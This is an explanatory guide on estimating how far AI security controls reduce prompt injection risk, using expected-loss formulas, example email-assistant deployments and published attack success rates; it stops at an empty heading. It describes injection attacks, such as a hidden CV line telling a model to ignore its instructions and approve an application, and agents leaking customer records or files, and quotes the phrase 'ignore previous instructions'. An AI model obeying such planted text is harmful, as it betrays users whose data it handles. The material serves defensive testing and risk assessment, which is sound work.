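# Estimating how much AI security controls reduce risk, and what to do when a number cannot be justified

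## What a risk-reduction figure claims

An AI security control is a safeguard that makes an attack on an AI system less likely to succeed, or less harmful when it does. Common controls include filters on what the system reads, limits on what it can access, redaction of sensitive data, and isolation from other systems. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "control" just as broadly, for any countermeasure against information security risk. Controls cost money and tend to get in users' way, so the people who pay for them ask how much risk each one removes. The answer can be a number, a rating such as "high", or a list of the attacks a design makes impossible.

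Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads incoming email, and a supplier offers a filter that "cuts risk by 90%". The company's security team must decide whether to rely on that figure. If it does, the company may give the assistant more access or drop another safeguard. Before the team can check the figure, it needs to know what quantity the filter is supposed to cut by 90%.

### The assistant and the attack on it

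The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. The company's developers write standing instructions, the software adds the email, and the model receives both as a single text called the prompt. Developers can give the model tools, which are functions it can call, for instance to search a database or send a message. An AI system that acts through tools is called an agent.

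Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey. SQL injection is a related attack on older software, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such boundary, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack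 in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, though a supplier who promises 90% is not claiming that.

What the remaining attacks can do depends on the deployment. A deployment is one AI system as an organisation uses it, including its model, tools, data, permissions, users and settings. The company is considering two deployments.

- **Deployment A.** The assistant reads an incoming email and helps a support employee understand it. Apart from the email, it sees only public product documents. It can do nothing except answer the employee.
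- **Deployment B.** The model, the filter and the incoming email are the same. Here the assistant also reads customer records and sends email.

In both deployments, anyone who knows the company's email address can put text in front of the model. The deployments differ in their attack paths, the routes from something an attacker can influence to a harmful result. In deployment A, the path from a hostile email ends with an employee reading a misleading answer. Deployment B adds a path in which a stranger's email causes the assistant to send out customer records in its own emails. David C argues that once a system calls tools, its owner should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

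### Attempts, successes and losses

A figure for "risk" in this setting usually means an expected loss. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's forerunner, offered federal agencies a procedure for calculating it in the *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which drew on the work of Robert Courtney of IBM. A team estimated the damage from an event in dollars and how many times a year the event would happen, multiplied the two, and kept a running total for each threat.

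For attacks, it helps to split the yearly frequency in two, as in the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a widely known scheme for putting security risk into money. One part is how often somebody acts in a way that may cause a loss. The other is the probability that such an act does cause one, which the FAIR Institute calls susceptibility. Applied to attack paths, the basic formula is:

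Expected yearly loss = the sum, over all attack paths, of (attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success)

The expected loss is L = N₁p₁M₁ + N₂p₂M₂ + … , with one term for each path, where N is the number of attempts, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and M is the loss per success.

Each term requires a choice about what to count. An "attempt" could be one hostile email or a campaign of fifty variants from the same sender. Either definition works, but N and p must use the same one for their product to be meaningful. The loss per success in deployment B would include response costs, fines and legal judgments, and reputational damage, all of which are among the FAIR Institute's six forms of loss. Some of these are hard to price. The National Bureau of Standards proposed using dollars even for a career ruined by a leak of confidential data, arguing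 that nobody had found a better common unit.

"Expected" means an average over many possible years. A loss of $1 million once in ten years has the same expected value as a loss of $100,000 every year, but a small company might survive only the smaller yearly losses. For that reason, the FAIR Institute also accepts results such as a 50% probability of losing more than $100,000 in the next twelve months. A supplier's 90% figure could refer to either measure. A filter that removes many small losses but misses a rare large one would score very differently on the two.

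### Two worlds, only one of them observed

Let L₀ be the expected yearly loss without the filter and L₁ the expected yearly loss with it, in the same deployment over the same year. The risk reduction is L₀ − L₁ in dollars a year, or (L₀ − L₁) / L₀ as a share of the loss without the filter. The remaining loss, L₁, is the residual risk.

"Cuts risk by 90%" means that L₁, the expected loss with the control, is a tenth of L₀, the expected loss without it. It doesn't give the size of either. The percentage is enough to choose between two filters for the same deployment, since L₀ is the same for both, but deciding whether to buy either one also requires an estimate of L₀. A 90% cut saves $1,800 a year if L₀ is $2,000, and $1.8 million a year if L₀ is $2 million. The larger saving could justify a much more expensive filter, though an expected loss of $200,000 a year would remain.

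The share also depends on which paths the supplier counted. A filter on incoming email does nothing about an attack that starts elsewhere, such as in text planted in a customer record. If deployment B has such a path, a 90% cut in risk on the email path reduces total risk by less than 90%. The share equals the fall in the probability of success only on a single path, and only if the number of attempts and the loss per success stay the same. That is the easiest interpretation of the supplier's figure to support with a test, but a test of the filter alone does not check whether attempts and losses stay the same.

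No one can observe both L₀ and L₁. With the filter on, the team can count blocked emails and any incidents that come to light. It cannot tell how many of the blocked emails would have worked, because the model might have ignored most of them. With the filter off, the team learns what gets through but can no longer observe the protected system. Comparing last year with this year is a weak substitute, since the attackers, the model and the volume of email may all have changed. The team can attack a copy of the deployment with and without the filter, but this measures the filter against its own testers rather than real attackers.

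Real attackers also respond to the control. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) calls this threat shifting. An attacker who meets a safeguard may wait, pick a less protected target, put in more resources, or switch to another method. Hostile emails cost little to send, so putting in more resources can mean sending more of them. If the filter makes each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed and attackers send ten times as many, the expected loss is unchanged. Attackers may also respond by making fewer attempts. According to the FAIR Institute, the chance that a rational attacker acts at all depends on the value, effort and risk the attacker sees in acting. A filter that makes the company look harder to attack could therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success, and the fall in p alone would then understate the filter's benefit.

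L₀ needs as careful a description as L₁, because other controls may be in place even without the filter. In a National Bureau of Standards example, protective measure A saved $24,000 a year on its own. Where measure B was already in place, adding A saved only another $6,000, because the two prevented many of the same losses. Likewise, a supplier who tested the filter on an unprotected assistant and a customer who already restricts what the assistant can send could arrive at different reductions for the same product and both be correct.

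Imprecise loss estimates are another difficulty. The Bureau considered estimates to within an order of magnitude good enough for most risk analysis, and it had teams round both damage and frequency to values a factor of ten apart. A 90% cut is exactly one step on that scale, so a team that estimated L₀ and L₁ separately, each to that accuracy, could find a 90% reduction even if the filter had done nothing. An error that inflates both losses by the same factor, such as an overestimate of the yearly number of attempts, cancels out of the share of loss removed but stays in the amount removed, which the team would compare with the filter's price.

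### Three kinds of assessment

Whether "90%" can go into any of these calculations depends on what kind of value it is. NIST distinguishes qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative assessments, and Schroeder and colleagues used the same definitions in 2024.

A qualitative assessment uses levels without numbers, such as very low, low, moderate, high and very high. Decision makers find these levels easy to understand, but there are so few that many risks end up on the same one. Experts may also disagree widely about where a risk belongs unless each level has a clear definition or good examples.

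A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins, scales or representative numbers whose values and meanings do not carry over to other contexts. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of an organisation at "level 3" of some model, where the 3 stands for a set of qualities, not a quantity. Bins can also mislead in small ways. NIST offers a scale from 0 to 100 on which 36 to 70 is one bin and 71 to 85 is the next. NIST itself says the difference between 70 and 71 is relatively insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 is relatively significant, yet the scale groups 70 with 36 rather than with 71.

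NIST requires the numbers in a quantitative assessment to keep both their meaning and their proportionality when somebody uses them outside it. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of 98% of authorised accounts belonging to current employees and 2% to former ones. Those percentages mean the same to an auditor, an insurer or a competitor. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, because a value twice as large must represent twice as much of whatever is being measured. Schroeder and colleagues treat an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no known distances between them, as a ranking rather than a measurement. Multiplication and division need a ratio scale, which has a true zero, such as money or a count of events. "Ninety per cent less" compares two values by division, so it makes sense only on a ratio scale.

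The supplier's figure may fail this condition even if nobody lied. Perhaps the assistant's score on the supplier's own ten-point risk scale fell from 10 to 1. That result is semi-quantitative, so the team cannot multiply it by a sum of money. Or perhaps the filter blocked 90 of 100 hostile test emails. That result is quantitative and keeps its meaning in any context, but only as a count of those test emails. Calling it a reduction in "risk" is misleading because it leaves out the attempts, the losses and the other attack paths, and the reader cannot see that they are missing. To make the 90% a quantitative statement about risk, the supplier would have to show how it arrived at both L₀ and L₁ for a stated deployment and period.

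Even then, expressing risk reduction as a number guarantees little. NIST warns that a quantitative assessment loses much of its rigour when it contains hidden subjective judgments or very uncertain values. It regards quantitative assessment as the best support for weighing costs against benefits, but adds that the expert time and tools required can outweigh the value of the numbers. Schroeder and colleagues recommend numbers where an organisation can gather real ones, and suggest that a qualitative assessment may be best for questions with no measurable number.

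### Reproducible and valid

The team could ask an outside assessor to repeat the supplier's work. If the assessor also gets 90%, the result is reproducible, which NIST defines as different experts producing the same results from the same data. A result is valid when it reflects what it is meant to measure. People easily confuse reproducibility with validity because agreement between independent assessors feels like confirmation.

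Suppose the supplier's test is a fixed list of 100 emails, all built around well-known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The supplier, the team and an auditor each run the list, and the filter blocks 90 emails every time. The result is reproducible, but it is not a valid measure of how far the filter reduces risk in deployment B, because an attacker who knows that such filters exist will word the attack differently.

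Suppose a skilled tester spends two days on deployment B and finds a wording that gets past the filter and makes the assistant email a customer record to an outside address. Her finding is that an attacker can extract customer data despite the filter. A second tester with the same access, instructions and time may find nothing. The first tester's finding would then be hard to reproduce, but it would still be valid because the attack did work.

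Much of the standard advice on assessment improves reproducibility. NIST recommends that organisations state their risk model openly, give a reason for each value they assign, and combine ratings using a fixed table. Two assessors who follow the same table will agree more often, even if the table is wrong. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the method, such as new attacks or real incidents. Because systems and threats change, the check does not last, and NIST puts a time limit on the validity of any risk assessment. Replacing the model behind an assistant or rewording an attack can make last year's 90% figure false, even if the assessors did their work correctly.

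## How tools, data and permissions change what a control achieves

The same filter, performing equally well, can save a company $500 a year in one deployment and $200,000 in another. The team therefore has to describe a deployment before judging a control for it.

### Describing the deployment

The table lists what the company's team should record, with entries for its two deployments. The last column shows which term of the expected-loss formula each entry mainly changes: attempts (N), probability of success (p) or loss per success (M).

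| What to record | Deployment A | Deployment B | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content that enters | Text of incoming email | Text of incoming email, text in customer records | N, and the number of attack paths |
| Tools the system can call | None | Search records, send email | M, and the number of attack paths |
| Data it can reach | The email, public product documents | All customer records | M |
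| Whose permissions it uses | None needed | An account that can read every record | M |
| Actions that need approval | None, since it takes no actions | None | p |
| Model and settings | Model version, thinking on or off, supplier's safeguards on or off | Same as A | p |

"Untrusted content" means anything that somebody outside the company's control could have written. Deployment B's customer records count, because customers may have typed some of the text. An agent that browses the web takes in far more. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the risks of its browser extension and counted every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible route for an attack. An attacker also doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic pointed out in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of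 a new model) that one hostile page can reach every agent that reads it. N therefore depends on how much an agent reads as well as on how many people want to attack the company.

Tools, data and permissions together mostly determine M. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both reach private data and act for the user, because the attacker can then get the data out. If deployment B lost either its access to records or its ability to send email, it could no longer send customer records to a stranger. Permissions set the scale of the damage. The same search tool exposes fifty customers if the assistant works through an account limited to open support cases, but the whole customer base if it works through an administrator's account. By David C's worst-case reasoning about tools, M is the loss from the most harmful thing that account could do. Valuable data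 may also attract more attempts, so a single entry can change more than one term.

An approval step lowers p because the attack fails whenever a person refuses the action, but how far it lowers p depends on that person. The technology news site VentureBeat advises companies to require human approval for high-risk operations. It also quotes Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" and thinks it unfair to ask users who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions. The team should therefore record more than "human approval: yes". It should record which actions wait for approval, who approves them and what that person sees. An approver who sees only "Send reply?" can't tell that the reply contains a customer's record, and so has no reason to refuse.

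The model's version and settings also change p, sometimes unpredictably. A common setting called "thinking" has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, thinking lowered the success rate of single attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding environments but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a browser. If a description gives only the model's name, p is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

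### The same filter in deployments A and B

Suppose both deployments face ten attempts a year and each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. A successful attempt costs $500 in deployment A, perhaps in staff time spent correcting a misleading answer. In deployment B it costs $200,000, because customer records have gone to a stranger. All figures in this example are illustrative.

- **Deployment A without the filter:** 10 × 0.20 × $500 = $1,000 a year
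- **Deployment B without the filter:** 10 × 0.20 × $200,000 = $400,000 a year

A filter that halves the probability of success, from 20% to 10%, saves $500 a year in A and $200,000 a year in B. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 50% reduction to both. A price of $5,000 a year would be ten times the savings in A but only one-fortieth of the savings in B.

Now suppose the team finds that deployment B also opens attachments, which the team's description had left out, and that the filter scans only email text. Five of the ten yearly attempts arrive in attachments.

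- **Email text, filtered:** 5 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $100,000 a year
- **Attachments, unfiltered:** 5 × 0.20 × $200,000 = $200,000 a year

The remaining loss is $300,000 instead of $200,000, and the filter's reduction in B falls from 50% to 25%. The filter itself hasn't changed, so a supplier who tests it with attacks in the text of emails would still measure 50%. If attackers notice the gap and move all ten attempts to attachments, the reduction falls to zero.

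The company could instead change the assistant's permissions so that it can access only the records of the customer whose case is open. Suppose a successful attack then costs $2,000. Without a filter, the expected loss in B falls by 99%, to 10 × 0.20 × $2,000 = $4,000 a year. The restriction also covers attachments, since it works the same way however the attack came in. Adding the filter would still cut the remaining loss by 25%, but that is now only $1,000 a year, so the company would do better not to pay $5,000 for it.

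### Measured results by type of use

Anthropic publishes attack success rates separately for several types of use. An attack success rate is the share of test attacks judged successful, under a stated set of attacks and number of attempts, and is evidence only about p.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade is adaptive, meaning it changes its attacks in response to the defence. In coding environments it never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal and no safeguards. In computer use, where the model operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking, Shade reached 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts without safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards, mainly classifiers that scan what the agent reads and alert the model to suspected injections, lowered that to 57.1%. Anthropic expects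 real attackers to succeed less often, because the test used a simplified scenario and an attacker optimised against Claude.

These results came from different attacks, so comparing them doesn't establish that narrow, constrained agents are safer, though that may well be true. VentureBeat took the results as a sign of this, describing them as the same attack moved from one setting to another. But Opus 4.5 with thinking had already held an earlier version of Shade to 0% in computer use, so Anthropic and Gray Swan had built a stronger version for that setting. The earlier version also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with thinking in computer use, the same as in coding, so the coding result may owe as much to the attacker as to the setting. By May 2026, Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for coding too, and it reached 57.5% of its goals against the unprotected Opus 4.8 within 200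 attempts.

If no attack succeeds without a safeguard, the test also can't be used to judge that safeguard, because the share of successful attacks it removes is zero divided by zero. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.6 therefore gives no evidence for or against its safeguards.

The next table makes the results as comparable as possible by giving the share of single attempts that succeeded with thinking on. The July 2026 figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

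| Model | Type of use | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8% | 9.7% | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 54% |
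| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70% | 0% | 100% |

The fall from 78.6% to 57.1% in computer use and the fall from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser do not show that Anthropic's safeguards became far better between February and May, or that they work far better in browsers. The two tests used different models and different attacks. Shade generated the computer-use attacks, whereas professional testers found the browser attacks by working against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on other models. The computer-use rate counts goals reached at least once in 200 attempts, so more attempts can only raise it, while the browser rate counts single attempts. Counting browser environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded changes the browser rates to 62.8% and 3.9%.

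The tests also differ greatly in size. The browser test had 129 environments, while Anthropic reports 14 test cases for computer use in the Opus 4.8 card. The Opus 4.6 percentages for computer use are also multiples of one fourteenth, so the fall from 78.6% to 57.1% is probably a fall from eleven cases to eight. With Opus 4.8, the share of computer-use cases broken within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1% with safeguards, but the whole increase came from one case in which one attempt out of 200 succeeded, and Anthropic found no statistically significant change.

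Even results for the same type of use may not be comparable over time. In the browser, with thinking and without safeguards, 0.29% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February and 31.5% succeeded against Opus 4.8 in May. Anthropic had replaced the earlier browser test with more complex environments and new attacks because it was no longer informative. Opus 4.8 scored near zero on the earlier test, so the higher rate does not mean it was a hundred times easier to attack. The browser rates in these two cards also leave out injections that the model never viewed, so a team that used one as p would have to count hostile pages viewed, rather than published, as N.

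Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. VentureBeat set the Opus 4.8 results beside OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5, a "robustness score" of 0.963, where higher is better. OpenAI had tested known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. That score cannot be converted into a browser attack success rate, and VentureBeat found no industry standard that would let buyers ask for comparable numbers.

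The type of use does matter when the tests are the same, though. In the July tests without safeguards and with thinking on, attacks in coding succeeded slightly less often against Claude Mythos 5 than against Opus 5 (0.45% of attempts versus 0.56%), but attacks in the browser succeeded eight times as often (29.7% versus 3.70%). A company that chose its browser agent based on the coding results could have chosen the more vulnerable model.

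The evidence for the newest models is mostly qualitative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it covers. That suggests an upgrade would not raise p for hostile email, but it does not give a value for p. Anthropic also found that, in coding and computer-use tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model it compared. The upgrade could therefore reduce the risk from prompt injection while increasing the risk from malicious users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that graphical computer use accounts for most of the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark.

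### The same safeguards on different models

Changing only the model, while keeping the safeguards and the attacker the same, shows most clearly how much depends on the model. Anthropic published such data for its browser extension in November 2025. The attacker combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic ran it against four models, first with no safeguards, then with the safeguards from the extension's original launch, then with improved ones. The last two columns are again calculations from Anthropic's rates.

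| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Removed by old | Removed by improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22% | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 22% | 86% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 8% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5% | 83% |

The old safeguards reduced successful attacks by about a fifth on the two Sonnet models, but may not have reduced them at all on the other two. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could explain the small drops for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A supplier who had tested the old safeguards only on Sonnet could have quoted a 22% reduction in good faith to a customer running Opus.

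The results for the improved safeguards vary much less, from 80% to 86% across all four. But for fixed N and M, the dollars saved are proportional to the fall in p in percentage points. The improved safeguards cut p by 11.8 points for Sonnet 4 and 6.6 points for Opus 4.5, so they would save a little over half as much on the stronger model.

Anthropic's browser tests from February 2026 show the same effect on a larger scale. They used 389 scenarios with ten attack texts each, and the same safeguards for every model. The safeguards cut the attack success rate from 16.23% to 0.46% for Sonnet 4.5, from 5.06% to 0.40% for Opus 4.5, and from 0.49% to 0.08% for Opus 4.6. If deployment B had these success rates, with its ten attempts a year and $200,000 per success, the safeguards would save about $315,000 a year on Sonnet 4.5, $93,000 on Opus 4.5 and $8,000 on Opus 4.6. The share of successful attacks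 removed falls much less, from 97% to 92% to 84%, so a supplier who advertises only that share would hide most of the difference in savings.

A control can lose its value as models improve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to add a reminder to every file it read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. By May 2026, Anthropic could no longer measure any security benefit from the reminder on any model in Claude Code, and removed it.

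But a newer model can be easier to attack. In computer use without safeguards, 0.46% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% against its successor, Opus 4.8. A company that upgraded in May and kept its old estimate of p would have underestimated it by a factor of about fifteen. A deployment description therefore needs the exact model version, rather than "Claude" or "the latest model", and a note to review the estimate when the version changes.

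A company also needs to know whether the supplier's safeguards are running. Anthropic switches its detectors on by default in most of its agent products, but VentureBeat warns that they do not come with the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. For a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 through the API, the closest published rate is 31.5%, not 0.5%. The true rate would differ from both figures because it also depends on the company's own prompts, permissions and data.

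### How controls interact

Deployment B will probably have several controls, and their combined effect cannot be found by adding their separate percentages. Suppose the filter on incoming email halves the number of successful attacks, as before, and that all attacks arrive in the email text. The company then adds a check on outgoing email that also halves the number when tested alone. Together, the two controls could stop anywhere from 50% to 100% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

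The answer depends on how much the two controls overlap. If both stop the same attacks, the second adds nothing, and B's expected loss stays at $200,000 a year. If each stops exactly the attacks the other misses, the loss falls to zero. If the controls fail independently, the outgoing check stops half of what the filter lets through, and the loss falls to $100,000.

Let a and b be the shares of successful attacks that two controls remove when each works alone. If neither control weakens the other, the pair removes at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b or 100%, whichever is smaller. If they fail independently, the pair removes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two controls that each remove 90% of successful attacks therefore remove 99% together if they fail independently, but only 90% if they stop exactly the same attacks. The residual risk is ten times larger in the second case, and the team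 cannot tell which case applies from either control's test result alone.

The safeguards behind the 0% for Opus 5 in the browser, which Anthropic calls "auto mode", combine probes that look for injected instructions in incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points, so an attack has to defeat both. The design supports the claim that an attack must defeat both, but it doesn't establish that the failures are statistically independent. An injection written to resemble an ordinary request might get past the probes and also lead to an ordinary-looking action that the classifier allows. Checking this would require attack success rates with each layer alone and with both, but Anthropic's browser results cover only no safeguards and the full set.

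Testing two controls together does not show how much either one achieves alone. According to VentureBeat, Meta combined a classifier for injected instructions with a tool that audits an agent's behaviour, and lowered attack success on a public benchmark of 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%, a 90% reduction. A company that installed only the classifier could not claim that reduction, or half of it, and would need to test the classifier on its own.

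Some controls work only if another one does. Suppose that in deployment B the filter now flags half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, without blocking any. An employee reviews only the outgoing messages prompted by flagged emails, and stops 80% of the flagged attacks. Together they remove 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of successes, which would save $160,000 a year. If the filter fails, the employee has nothing to review and the saving is zero. Similarly, the classifiers that Anthropic described for Opus 4.6 mainly alert the model to a suspected injection, so their effect depends partly on how the model responds. That may be one reason the same safeguards helped some models more than others.

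How well isolation protects data depends on the exceptions it allows. VentureBeat reports that researchers at the security company PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, to leak confidential files over a connection that its isolation permitted. The user did not have to approve anything. The attack worked with a Haiku model and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, so a stronger model did not make up for the gap in the isolation.

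Controls can also fail together because they share a weak point. If half of B's attacks arrive in attachments and the company buys a second filter that also scans only the text of emails, the combined reduction cannot exceed 50%, however much either filter improves. Two controls might also rely on the same language model, administrator account or text-extraction software. To find these overlaps, the team can mark on the deployment description which entries each control relies on and look for any marked more than once.

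A safeguard can make a system slightly worse in other respects. When certain safety classifiers trigger on Opus 5, the conversation switches to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with this fallback scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of the model's own conduct, because Opus 4.8 does worse on them. Anthropic still judged the whole system safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm. Testing only the classifiers or only Opus 5 would have missed this effect.

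## Testing a control against attacks

Published attack success rates describe other people's deployments, so the company's team decides to test the filter on a copy of deployment B. The team wants to estimate p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, with and without the filter. Sending hostile emails to a copy of the assistant is easier than deciding what the denominator of the resulting success rate should be.

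### The rate and the quantity behind it

Suppose the team sends 200 hostile emails and 40 of them succeed. The 20% success rate for those emails is only an estimate of what the team needs, which is the probability that an attempt by the attackers it expects to face will succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among participants matters mainly as an estimate for future patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

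An estimand has no definite value until someone defines it. Chouldechova and colleagues define theirs with a probabilistic threat model. The model specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, such as their knowledge and resources. Their examples come from jailbreaking, where a user tries to make a model comply with a harmful request, but the approach also applies to prompt injection.

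Any claim that a control works compares two rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands, the quantities being estimated, be worth comparing. A trial comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its own estimand. Confidence intervals and significance tests address sampling error, so they can't fix a failure of either condition.

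### Defining success and choosing goals

In deployment B, a successful attack could mean that the assistant tries to send a customer record to a stranger, or that the record actually leaves the company. The choice affects which controls appear effective. A check on outgoing email acts only after the assistant tries to send something, so a team that counted attempts would measure no benefit from it.

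Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, defined a successful attack precisely enough for a program to check. An attack aimed at a harmful action succeeded if the agent's output called the harmful tool. An attack aimed at stealing data succeeded only if the agent called one tool to fetch the data and then another to send it. They included garbled outputs in the total but never counted them as successes. That is reasonable for measuring attacks, but a control that broke the agent would score very well. The team should therefore also run ordinary emails through the filter and report how many the assistant still handles properly.

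The goals should come from the attack paths in the deployment description, weighted by how often the team expects attackers to pursue each one. A careless list can make the attack success rate meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. Under OpenAI's policy, complying was clearly prohibited for one of the ten requests about political activities, borderline for seven, and clearly allowed for two. Answering the allowed ones raises the measured success rate even though it doesn't violate the policy. The equivalent mistake in deployment B would be counting an attack as successful when an email gets the assistant to reveal a public product document.

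### Fixing the attacker's knowledge and budget

The choice of attacker can affect a test's result more than the choice of control. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The study used adaptive attackers, some automated and some human, and gave them a lot of computing power. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

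A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four filters that try to detect injections, three let adaptive attacks through more than 90% of the time and the fourth did so 71% of the time. The company is considering a filter of this kind, so the filter results are the most relevant to it.

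Zhan and colleagues got a similar result when they tested eight defences on two agents built on small open models. They used 100 test cases, half aimed at harmful actions and half at stealing data. Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against one agent and 9% against the other. Most defences lowered the 56% rate, in one case to 12%. Once the attackers adapted, their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents. One trained detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

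Neither study gives a value of p for ordinary hostile email. Zhan and colleagues let the attacker inspect the inner workings of both the agent and the defence. Nasr and colleagues fed the filters' confidence scores back to their automated attacker, whereas a stranger emailing the company would see at most a reply. They say they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. But keeping a defence's workings secret doesn't make it safe. One of the 12 relies on a hidden check, and attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Collectively, the participants broke every scenario in a selected subset, often with limited feedback, while the automated attacker broke 69%.

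Even automated attackers differ widely in how often they succeed. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds and sees each reply before trying again. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the defender, another copy of the model succeeded in 15 of 105 contests, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 105. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have measured a success rate one fifth as high as a tester who used Opus 4.6. Three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but at three times the cost.

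The test conditions also include whether the defender has access to earlier messages. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender treated every message as a new conversation, and in 31% when it had access to the earlier rounds. If deployment B handles each email separately, a test in one long conversation could underestimate p.

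The team could run two tests, one with an attacker who sends a few well-known injections and one with a skilled tester who knows about the filter and has several days to get past it. It should report the two rates separately because they apply to different attackers, and an average would not be a good estimate for either.

### Running the test with and without the control

The two runs should differ only in the control. The tester should send the same emails in both runs if the list of attacks is fixed. An adaptive attacker should start afresh against each version of the deployment, with the same knowledge and budget. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the 9% rate for the more resistant agent came from unadapted attacks on the undefended agent, while the rates above 50% came from adapted attacks on the defended one. The defences may not have made the agent easier to attack, because adapted attacks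 might have done even better against the undefended agent. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how much any of the eight defences reduced success against an adaptive attacker.

Jain and colleagues tested models with and without their control against an adaptive attacker. The control was a paragraph of instructions telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios and three defender models, it reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 of 270 contests, or by 36%. The effect varied widely by scenario. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 of 45 to none. In a scenario where the attacker wanted another user's secret, they stayed at 18 of 45. A company worried mainly about leaked customer data could install this control because of the 36% reduction and see no fewer leaks. The team should therefore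 report results for each attacker goal as well as the total.

Splitting the results this way requires more trials. Jain and colleagues initially ran five contests for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender. Increasing this to 60 for nine of the combinations narrowed the average 95% confidence interval from 57 percentage points to 18. Alternating between the two versions during the test also helps, because a supplier may update its model partway through. If all the runs without the filter come first, the team could mistake the effect of an update for that of the filter.

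### Judging the outcomes

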